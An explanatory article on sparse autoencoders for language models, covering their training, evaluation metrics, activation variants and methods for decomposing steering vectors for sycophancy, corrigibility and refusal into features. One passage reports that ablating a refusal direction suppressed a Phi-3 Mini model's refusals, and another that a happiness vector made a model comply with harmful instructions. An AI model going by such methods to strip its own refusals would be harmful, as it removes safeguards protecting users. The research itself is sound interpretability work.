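Suppose also that an SAE has already learned these directions, that its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and that it has no biases. Each feature's row in the encoder is then the same as its direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the weights in this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but kept a bias in the encoder.

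If only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which equals the original activation.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE picks out the right two features but gives each a strength of 0.5, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the true activation. The strengths are too low because the two directions point partly away from each other, so each feature lowers the other's dot product by 0.5.

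Different encoder weights can correct this. If the row for feature 1 is (1, 0.58) and the row for feature 2 is (0, 1.15), both give 1 on d₁ + d₂, and the reconstruction is exact. But on d₁ + d₃ the row for feature 1 gives 0, so the SAE misses that feature. Doubling every row of the original encoder makes the reconstruction exact for all three pairs, but a feature that is active alone then comes back at twice its strength. No choice of weights gives the right strengths for both pairs and single features. The row for feature 1 would have to give 1 on d₁ and 0 on both d₂ and d₃, but the three directions add up to zero, so the row's values on them must also add up to zero. Training will favour whichever combinations are common in the data.

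Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder differ for this reason. In their SAEs, features with similar directions had encoder rows that were further apart, which helped to distinguish the features. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

A better encoder cannot remove all of the ambiguity. Because the directions add up to zero, d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃. The activation (0.5, 0.87) could therefore mean that features 1 and 2 are both present, or that feature 3 has a negative strength in the model. ReLU rules out −d₃ because it prevents negative strengths, but it still allows other combinations, such as 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃, which also equals (0.5, 0.87). The penalty is lower for d₁ + d₂, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 5. The SAE's output of d₁ + d₂ is therefore a result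 of assumptions built into its design, not of evidence in the activation.

Directions in real activation spaces overlap much less than these three, but the task is still to recover a long list of strengths from a shorter list of numbers. This is possible only because most of the strengths are zero, and finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

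### Training in practice

The researcher first runs the language model over a lot of ordinary text, without changing its weights, and records the activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations, so that each training batch mixed many kinds of text. They trained on 8 billion of them, and thought that more data made the SAE features sharper and easier to interpret. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team discarded extremely large activations, which occurred most often at the first token of a text, to keep training stable.

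The choice of layer depends on the purpose. To explain a steering vector from layer 13, a researcher needs an SAE trained on layer 13. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had no particular behaviour in mind and chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected this layer to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token.

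The researcher also chooses the SAE's width, or number of features. A wider SAE rebuilds activations more accurately and may split a broad concept into narrower ones, but it takes more computation to train. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error levelled off grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.65. At that rate, an SAE with ten times as many features needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Computation grows with the width multiplied by the number of tokens, so it would rise about 45-fold. Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

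During training, some SAE features die, meaning they stop activating on any text. Ordinary training cannot revive them because ReLU outputs a constant zero for them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features could die if they did nothing to prevent it. They also report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

There are several remedies for dead features. Four times during training, Bricken and colleagues identified features that had not activated for 12,500 steps and reset them to respond to activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features miss. Only 7 per cent of the features in their largest SAE were dead. The Qwen team used the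 same extra term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

A feature can also be useless even if it sometimes activates. Some of Bricken and colleagues' SAE features activated about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of these were interpretable. They attribute these features to the training process, not to the language model.

### Measuring the result

The average number of active features per token, known as L0, measures sparsity. The fraction of variance unexplained measures reconstruction error. It is the SAE's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect SAE scores 0 and one that always outputs the average scores 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two published SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each with about 16,000 features.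 One used an average of 38 features per token and left 23 per cent of the variance unexplained. The other used 76 and left 19 per cent.

However, a small error can matter a lot if it affects something the model relies on. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They often report the result as a fraction of loss recovered:

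(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss" here means the language model's prediction error, and "with zeros" means the researcher has replaced the activation with a list of zeros. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with zeros and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 4.5 / 5.0, or 90 per cent.

All of these measures depend on how strong the penalty is. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model at three values of λ:

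| λ | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

A list of nine features is easier to read than a list of 82, but it leaves out more of the activation. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a point where adding more active features would suddenly stop helping, but found a smooth trade-off. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

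The loss recovered can also make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues point out that replacing the residual stream with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE scores 98.2 per cent on this measure for GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute.

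None of these numbers measures whether the SAE features mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one feature per token. It could have a separate direction for every possible activation, so its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but it would explain nothing.

### L1, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Most variants of the original SAE change the rule that determines which features are active. Suppose that four features have readings of 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 on one token and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 on another, before the encoder applies ReLU. Suppose also that readings below 0.5 are only interference from other features. ReLU sets the negative reading to zero but keeps the other seven, including three that are only interference.

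The L1 penalty pushes the small readings down to zero, for instance by lowering every bias by 0.5. The strengths become 2.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 on one token and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 on the other. The right four features remain active, but each is too weak by 0.5. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it happens because the L1 penalty depends on the size of the strengths and not just their number. For example, if a feature's correct strength is 2 and λ is 1, the strength f that minimises the loss (2 − f)² + f is 1.5.

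TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. But every token gets the same number of features, even if it needs more or fewer. With k = 2, the SAE in this example would discard the genuine reading of 0.8 on one token and keep the spurious reading of 0.2 on the other.

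JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. With all the thresholds at 0.5, the strengths are 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0 on one token and 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 on the other, which are the correct values. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined this function with a penalty on the number of active features rather than on their strengths.

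Thresholds are difficult to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing on a given token, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. But the loss averaged over many tokens does change with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the few readings very close to the threshold. The researcher still cannot set the number of active features in advance, and has to train several SAEs with different penalties to get close to a target.

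BatchTopK combines the advantages of the two methods. It keeps the four largest readings across both tokens (3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8) rather than the two largest on each. One token then has three active features and the other has one, but the average is still two. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that a token's active features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

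BatchTopK does not clearly outperform JumpReLU. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better at both rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, it rebuilt activations more accurately at every sparsity level they tried but preserved predictions better only at the sparsest. They did not test whether people could interpret the features, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU and TopK features about equally easy to interpret. So most of the progress from L1 to these newer methods has been in accuracy at a given sparsity.

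### The founding results, 2023 and 2024

The mathematics behind SAEs comes from sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and engineers used in the 1990s to write images as sparse sums of learned directions. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 did much to establish the use of SAEs on language models.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Each training run used 5 million to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. To test whether the SAE features were interpretable, they showed GPT-4 some texts that activated a feature and asked it to describe what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other texts. They scored each feature by the correlation between the predicted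 and actual activations.

The first five features from layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the one that scored 0.55 as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 to actions performed by a subject or object. These scores are modest, but in the early layers the average SAE feature scored well above individual entries of the residual stream, random directions and principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The SAEs in this comparison had only twice as many features as the layer had dimensions.

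The reconstructions were also rough. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted them for the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is about the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied an even simpler language model, with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the neurons' activations, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which its strength is above 5. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

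One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The scale covered the rater's confidence in an explanation and how well the explanation fitted the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for the SAE features and 0 for the neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. The SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5 per cent.

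High automated scores can reflect simple patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In a control experiment in the same paper, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude described the features and predicted their activity, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them very easy to describe. The human rater preferred the features from the real model.

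The main question these papers left open was whether the method would work on large models. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They found features that responded to the same concept in several languages, and others for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. They tested how well individual features could predict the answers to 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, rather than asking people for ratings. On this test, wider SAEs generally did better in GPT-2 Small. They acknowledged that many GPT-4 features were not yet specific enough, because randomly chosen examples of the text that activated them often did not fit a single concept.

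### SAEs that anyone can download

For some popular open-weight models, a researcher with a steering vector can use an existing SAE instead of training one. Google's Gemma Scope (2024) covers the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers Gemma 3. Both use JumpReLU. Llama Scope (2024) covers Llama-3.1-8B and uses TopK. All three collections include SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer. They also include transcoders, which approximate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing an activation.

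*Qwen-Scope*, released in 2026, provides SAEs for every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, but only for the residual stream. The SAEs have from about 32,000 to 128,000 features and use TopK with 50 or 100 active features. For most of the models, each SAE has 16 times as many features as its layer has dimensions.

Six of the seven models are base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer as an assistant. But researchers usually study behaviours such as sycophancy in chat models. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3-30B-Instruct, while the collection covers only the base version of that model. Anyone who wanted to use the collection's SAEs on the sycophancy vectors from that study would first have to check how well the SAEs rebuild the chat model's activations.

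*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of this gap with JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. These SAEs were trained on a public text dataset, so other researchers can repeat the training more closely than they can for the SAEs from the Gemma and Qwen teams, which used proprietary data.

Some researchers still train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3-4B using a public software library with its default settings. Each SAE has 26,624 features, 192 of which are active on each token.

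### What an SAE offers beyond a single direction

Training an SAE does not require choosing a behaviour or collecting examples of it, unlike finding a behavioural direction. It can therefore turn up features that nobody thought to look for, which contrastive pairs rarely do. The Qwen team describes a case in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt but unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its reply. The team ranked the SAE features by how active they were on the reply and found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. They did not need to build a dataset of mixed-language replies first, because the SAE had already learned the feature.

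An SAE also learns many directions at once from the same activations. The researcher who found that the happiness vector made a model comply with harmful instructions had only the vector and its effects to study. With an SAE for the same layer, they could compare the vector with tens of thousands of other directions, one of which might represent compliance.

An SAE's description also changes from token to token. A steering vector usually adds the same numbers at every position, but a reply can be sycophantic in different ways at different tokens. It might first call the question brilliant and then agree with the user's false claim that 18 − 12 = 5. An SAE could show a feature for praise on the word "brilliant" and a different feature for agreement a few words later, whereas a single sycophancy score would combine the two.

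All of this depends on the SAE having learned suitable features, which training without labels does not guarantee. The loss rewards directions that help reconstruct activations from ordinary text, and sycophantic replies may make up very little of that text. Even if the SAE has learned the right features, they are identified only by number at first, and the researcher still has to work out which of the 65,536 directions represents flattery.

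## Writing a steering vector as a sum of features

A steering vector from layer 14 has as many entries as an activation from layer 14, so the obvious way to explain it is to feed it to an SAE trained on that layer and read off the active features. Mayne and colleagues tried this in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. As a control, they also fed the SAE a vector of zeros, which represents no behaviour at all. The five strongest features, with their strengths, were almost the same each time:

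| Rank | Vector of zeros | Corrigibility vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (89.06) | 4888 (95.04) | 4888 (90.90) |
| 2 | 15603 (35.94) | 15603 (36.34) | 15603 (36.69) |
| 3 | 7589 (19.80) | 12695 (22.64) | 7589 (19.32) |
| 4 | 15471 (11.84) | 7589 (18.89) | 15471 (12.38) |
| 5 | 2350 (10.74) | 2350 (11.35) | 2350 (10.52) |

Features 4888 and 15603 ranked highest for all seven behaviours. A researcher who looked them up and used them to explain sycophancy would be describing the SAE rather than the steering vector. Feature 12695 is the only sign that the corrigibility vector had any influence, because it is not in the top five for the vector of zeros.

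### Why a vector of zeros activates features

The encoder computes each feature's strength from a dot product plus a bias. For a vector of zeros, every dot product is zero, so the biases alone determine which features are active. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so their dot products are small and the biases still mostly determine the result.

Making the steering vector longer does not help, because it also lacks components that are present in every ordinary activation. On random text, for example, activations extend far in the negative direction of feature 4888. The SAE has learned a large positive bias that cancels this and keeps the feature's average reading near zero. The activations for both prompts in a contrastive pair contain this constant component, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the bias with nothing to cancel.

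Suppose the bias is 90 and the two prompts have dot products of −88 and −91. Adding the bias gives 2 and −1, so the feature is weakly active on one prompt and off on the other. The difference between the two activations has a dot product of 3. If the researcher feeds this difference to the SAE, the SAE adds the bias and outputs a strength of 93. Making the vector ten times longer raises the output to 120, which is even less accurate.

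A steering vector is the difference between two activations, but the SAE processes it as if it were a single activation.

### Features that the vector removes

The encoder's second fault is that it cannot give a feature a negative strength, although steering can weaken a feature as well as strengthen it. Setting all the biases to zero would not fix this.

Suppose three features, for praise, criticism and politeness, have strengths of (3, 0, 1) on a sycophantic answer and (0, 2, 1) on the alternative. The difference is (3, −2, 0), so the steering vector adds praise, removes criticism and leaves politeness unchanged. An SAE cannot output the −2, so at best it recovers the praise and omits the criticism.

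The SAE can also assign a positive strength to a feature that neither answer contains. Suppose a fourth feature, for reassurance, has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with criticism and is at right angles to praise. Removing two units of criticism gives a dot product of −2 × −0.82 = 1.64 with reassurance. If the encoder uses the features' directions as weights, the SAE gives reassurance a strength of 1.64, although its strength was zero on both answers.

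Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features like this. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible answers and inactive on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector points away from it, and the SAE gave the feature a strength of zero. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of answer, but its cosine similarity with feature 14004 is −0.82, and the SAE included it in the sum.

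Negative components are common. Of the features that were active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the negative prompts. That share would also be about half if the differences were mostly noise, so the largest differences are better evidence. Among the 100 features whose average strength differed most between the two kinds of prompt, between 44 and 58 were stronger on the negative prompts, depending on the behaviour (56 for sycophancy).

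There may be no single correct choice between "less of feature 14004" and "more of feature 3517". Both descriptions can fit the same numbers, just as d₁ + d₂ was the same vector as −d₃ in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description may depend on the activation the vector is added to. If the activation already contains criticism, the vector reduces it, but if it contains none, the vector might activate reassurance instead. If so, a steering vector has no fixed set of features, and an explanation of it must also specify the kind of text.

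### What the wedding vector needed

Leaving out the negative side can ruin a steering vector. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) used an SAE to study two of the vectors that Turner and colleagues made for GPT-2-XL. For each version of a vector, the team measured how often the steered text contained words on the target topic and how much the vector worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text.

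The first vector was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". The strongest SAE feature at the end of the word "Anger" clearly represented anger, though it made up only 16 per cent of the total strength of the active features. For the same amount of damage, adding this feature's direction alone produced more angry text than adding the whole vector.

The second vector came from subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". Most of the strong features on the positive sentence were easy to interpret. Several responded to the word "weddings", and others to plurals, "constantly" and the spaces the team had added to make the two sentences equally long. But a vector made only from these interpretable features steered much worse than the original.

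The team then ran both sentences through the SAE separately and subtracted one reconstruction from the other. The result steered almost as well as the original vector, and slightly better at very low and very high strengths. To find out what the hand-picked list had lacked, the team started with the ten strongest features on the positive sentence, then subtracted features that were active only on the negative one. Subtracting three to five of them improved the vector drastically. These features seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and the team did not know why removing them made the model write more about weddings.

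So a list of features can look like a sensible explanation of a wedding vector and still leave out much of what makes it work. The SAE was more useful for finding features to remove. The original vector steered better after the team removed its two space features.

### Fitting the vector without the encoder

Both of the faults that Mayne and colleagues identified are in the encoder. The decoder's directions may still be good, and *Progress Update #1* describes a way to use them alone, called gradient pursuit. It builds up a sum of feature directions step by step:

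1. Subtract the current sum from the steering vector to get the part that is still unexplained.
2. Take the dot product of that part with every feature direction, and add the feature with the largest one to the sum.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the features chosen so far to reduce the remaining error, and set any negative coefficient to zero.
4. Repeat until the sum has the desired number of features.

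Suppose the steering vector is (2.6, 0.8), and two of the available directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with the vector are 2.6 and 2.2, so the procedure chooses (1, 0) first, with a coefficient of 2.6. This leaves (0, 0.8), which the other direction matches better. If the first coefficient stayed at 2.6, the second would be 0.64 and some error would remain. Adjusting the coefficients to 2 and 1 reproduces the vector exactly. Gradient pursuit only approximates this adjustment, because doing so is faster on the chips used for language models.

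There is no bias term, so a vector of zeros gives an empty list of features, but negative coefficients are still not allowed. One could drop this rule, since older versions of the algorithm allow either sign, but then the choice between "less criticism" and "more reassurance" would depend only on which fits the vector better.

Gradient pursuit worked well on a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion parameters. It chose two SAE features that both seemed related to refusal, judging by the text that activated them most strongly, though one seemed to respond more to apologies. Removing the combination of these two directions from the model's activations suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original direction, and did not lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting their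 average feature strengths identified the same two features, so the algorithm is less likely to have picked them by chance. However, the test used only 100 requests, and the results got worse with more or fewer than two features.

It was much less successful with a sycophancy vector for the same model. It chose three features. One was active on answers to questions, including some wrong answers, another on repeated phrases, and the third just after the answer to a multiple-choice question. None obviously represents flattery or deference, and they may reflect the dataset's multiple-choice format more than sycophancy. When a user suggested eating candy for every meal, the original vector made the model endorse the idea, though not very coherently. With the vector rebuilt from the three features, the model first agreed and then told the user it was a bad idea. In two Gemma models, no small combination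 of features reproduced the sycophancy vector's effect at all.

When the researchers compared the strength of the feature for repeated phrases across the four options of multiple-choice questions, it was highest on the correct option 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It was a much weaker guide on a different test of truthfulness. These results could mean that the sycophancy vector contains information about whether an answer is correct, which would be hard to guess from the text that activates the feature.

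### Fitting the effect instead of the vector

Gradient pursuit approximates the whole vector, including parts that have no effect on the behaviour. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a small set of features that produces the same behaviour as a task vector, a vector that makes a model perform a simple task without instructions or examples.

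To make a task vector for antonyms, a researcher gives the model prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and averages the activations at the arrows. Adding this average to a prompt that contains only "fast →" makes the model more likely to continue with "slow". In Gemma-1-2B, feeding a task vector directly to an SAE activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the SAE's reconstruction was noticeably less effective than the original vector.

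Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore used the SAE's output only as a starting point. They steered the model with the weighted sum of feature directions, measured how well it performed the task, and adjusted the coefficients to minimise

loss = prediction error on the task + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

The penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero, much as the L1 penalty does in SAE training. Across several models and SAEs, the procedure removed 50 to 80 per cent of the active features without weakening the effect on the task.

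Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active on "and", just before the antonym appears. Most of these features improved performance on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation was an exception, because the vectors for translating from English into different languages all shared a general feature for switching to a foreign language and needed another feature to specify which language. Ideally, an explanation of the sycophancy vector would have the same structure, with a shared feature for agreeing and others for what the model agrees with.

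However, the procedure may change the vector it is supposed to explain. An earlier post on the same method, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, rates its faithfulness to the original vector as "low". In the post's experiments on Phi-3 Mini, the method reduced about 100 active features to between 8 and 15, and the resulting vectors often performed better than the originals. They also worked at much earlier layers, where the originals did not. This is useful for controlling the model, but it suggests that the optimisation had found new ways to make the model perform the task. Applying the method to sycophancy would show which SAE features can make the model sycophantic, but these may not be the features in the original vector.

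### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

If a researcher still has the contrastive pairs, there is a more direct solution, which Mayne and colleagues propose at the end of their paper. Instead of subtracting the activations and encoding the result, one can encode the two activations and subtract the results:

difference in features = average of [f(positive prompt i) − f(negative prompt i)]

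Here f(…) is the list of feature strengths that the SAE gives for a prompt. The SAE receives only ordinary activations, so its biases work as intended. The subtraction happens afterwards, so coefficients can be negative. In the earlier example, this method gives (3, −2, 0) directly, with no contribution from reassurance.

Encoding each prompt also keeps information that is lost in averaging. In the earlier example, two different datasets gave the same steering vector, but a researcher with a list of features for every prompt can tell the datasets apart from how often the flattery and deference features occur together. A warmth feature that rises in half the pairs and falls in the other half disappears from the average but is visible in the individual pairs.

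*Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) uses this by selecting features whose difference varies little from pair to pair. It keeps features that are consistently active on either the positive prompts or the negative ones.

The main weakness of this method is that it uses two SAE reconstructions for every pair, and each leaves out part of the activation. If the SAE has no feature for deference, or represents it poorly, deference will not show up in the feature differences. The researcher therefore has to check that a vector rebuilt from those differences still steers the model.

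There is some evidence that steering vectors built from SAE features work better than ordinary ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) encoded positive and negative examples separately, selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two sets, and built steering vectors from them. When they steered Llama-2-7B to write with a target sentiment, the success rate was 60 per cent with the SAE vector, compared with 45 per cent with an ordinary difference-in-means vector and 38 per cent without steering. In Gemma-2-2B the gain over difference in means was smaller, from 42 to 47 per cent, and on a test of knowledge conflicts the SAE vector did slightly worse. On AxBench, another steering benchmark, simple methods outperformed SAEs.

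Liu and colleagues tested vectors with 100 to 1,500 features. Even a list of 100 features is hard to read as an explanation, and its order doesn't reliably show which features matter most. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from those ranked 51 to 150. In some of the 32 runs, the new set steered better than the original top 100.

They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad concept among several features with similar directions. Suppose an SAE has separate features for praising a question, praising an essay and praising a plan. If most of the contrastive pairs are about questions, only the first feature will rank highly, although steering with any of the three might make the model more flattering. When Liu and colleagues added features with directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones, the success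 rate usually rose, for example from 60 to 63 per cent on sentiment in Llama-2-7B. This suggests grouping similar features before naming them when explaining a vector.

Some users of the method again discard the negative values. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) takes the features that increase most in the target text and adds up their directions with equal weights, which turns (3, −2, 0) into (1, 0, 0). This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to compare ways of choosing when to steer while keeping the direction the same. But it is an incomplete description of how the two kinds of text differ, because it leaves out everything that the target text has less of.

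### Cleaning the vector without listing its parts

The same comparison of feature strengths can also improve a steering vector without explaining it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored each feature by the difference between its average strengths on positive and negative examples, divided by how much its strength varies within each group. They multiplied the strengths of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, left the others unchanged and decoded the result. Then they added back the part of the activation that the SAE had not reconstructed, and computed a difference-in-means vector or a probe from the altered activations as usual.

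In Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy vector made an additional 18 per cent of replies sycophantic before this treatment and 24 per cent after it. For a vector from a linear probe, the figure rose from 10 to 22 per cent. For corrigibility, it rose from 28 to 30 per cent with the difference-in-means vector and from 6 to 20 per cent with the probe vector.

With only 50 test prompts per behaviour, an improvement from 18 to 24 per cent is a difference of three replies. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values for the number of amplified features, from 50 to 50,000, and five multipliers, so they had many more chances to find a good setting for the new vectors than for the old ones.

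Even if the improvement is real, we learn little from it about what the sycophancy vector contains. The new vector still includes all the features that were not amplified and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Keeping these parts protects the vector's effect from the SAE's errors, but it also means the amplified features do not fully describe the vector. The experiment does suggest that an ordinary sycophancy vector contains much that does not contribute to sycophancy.

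### Describing what the vector does to the text

One can describe a steering vector by the features that become more common in the steered model's text, rather than by the features the vector contains. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generated text with and without a steering vector, ran both sets of text through the model again and encoded the activations with an SAE. The difference in average feature strengths between the two sets describes the vector's effect. This works for any vector, even if the contrastive pairs are unavailable, and doesn't require the SAE to encode the vector itself.

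Steering with a feature can have an effect quite different from what the feature is active on. One SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the name of a month after a day, such as "January" in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with its direction, the model wrote the digits of years, and the features that increased included ones for the number two, a space before a number and the last digit of a year. Steering with a feature for "say" similarly increased one for "hello". These effects make sense because a year often follows a month and a greeting often follows "say".

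This distinction could matter a great deal for the sycophancy vector. If steering increases the praise features, the vector might contain praise, or deference that later layers turn into praise. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument also applies here, because two vectors that produce the same text will have the same effects on this measure even if they contain different things.

The description can also be hard to interpret. In the month example, the largest change was in a feature that is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its average strength rose by 4.6, compared with 1.4 for the feature with the second-largest change.

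Chalnev and colleagues mainly wanted to make better steering vectors. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, fitted a linear function that predicts a vector's effect from its entries, and used that function to construct vectors that increase a chosen feature while changing little else. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the resulting text matched the target and how coherent it was, and they multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. The new wedding vector's best score was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary contrastive vector and 0.24 for the SAE feature's own direction. The new vectors scored highest on seven of nine topics. On praise, the new vector and the SAE feature's own direction both scored 0.28, and the contrastive vector scored 0.13.

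The same measurement could help detect side effects. It might have shown that the happiness vector was increasing features for compliance in replies to harmful requests, even if the researcher had only been looking for changes in tone. But the researcher would still have needed to include such requests, because the method can describe only the text that the model generates.

### Steering Vector Dissection

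The methods described so far use an SAE trained on ordinary text, and that SAE may have learned few features related to the behaviour. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train a very small SAE on the differences from which the steering vector is computed. They tested this method, Steering Vector Dissection, at two layers each in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They used two pairs of datasets. In one, the positive examples were questions and answers about biomedical research, and the negative examples were general instructions and replies. In the other, the positive examples were highly unsafe requests and replies, and the negative examples were safe ones. They sampled 8,192 examples from each dataset and recorded the activations at every token of the replies.

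These examples do not come in pairs, so the method first matches them. For each positive activation, it finds the negative activation with the highest cosine similarity in the same batch and subtracts it. An activation contains information about the current token and its context. If the token is "the" in an unsafe reply, subtracting the activation of a similar token in a safe reply should cancel much of what they share and leave the difference in context. Several positive activations can share the same negative one, but searching within batches prevents a few negative activations from being matched with all the positive ones.

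The second step is to train the SAE on these differences. It has only 16 features, with an average of four active on each difference, and its decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the 16 directions. This addresses both faults that Mayne and colleagues described. Differences are now the kind of input the SAE was trained on. Feature strengths still cannot be negative, but if the positive examples consistently contain less criticism, the SAE can learn "less criticism" as a separate direction.

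In the third step, GPT-5.4 labels the directions. The researchers steer the model with each direction on ten general instructions, and GPT-5.4 describes how the replies differ from the unsteered ones. The label therefore depends on how a direction changes the model's replies, not on the text that activates it.

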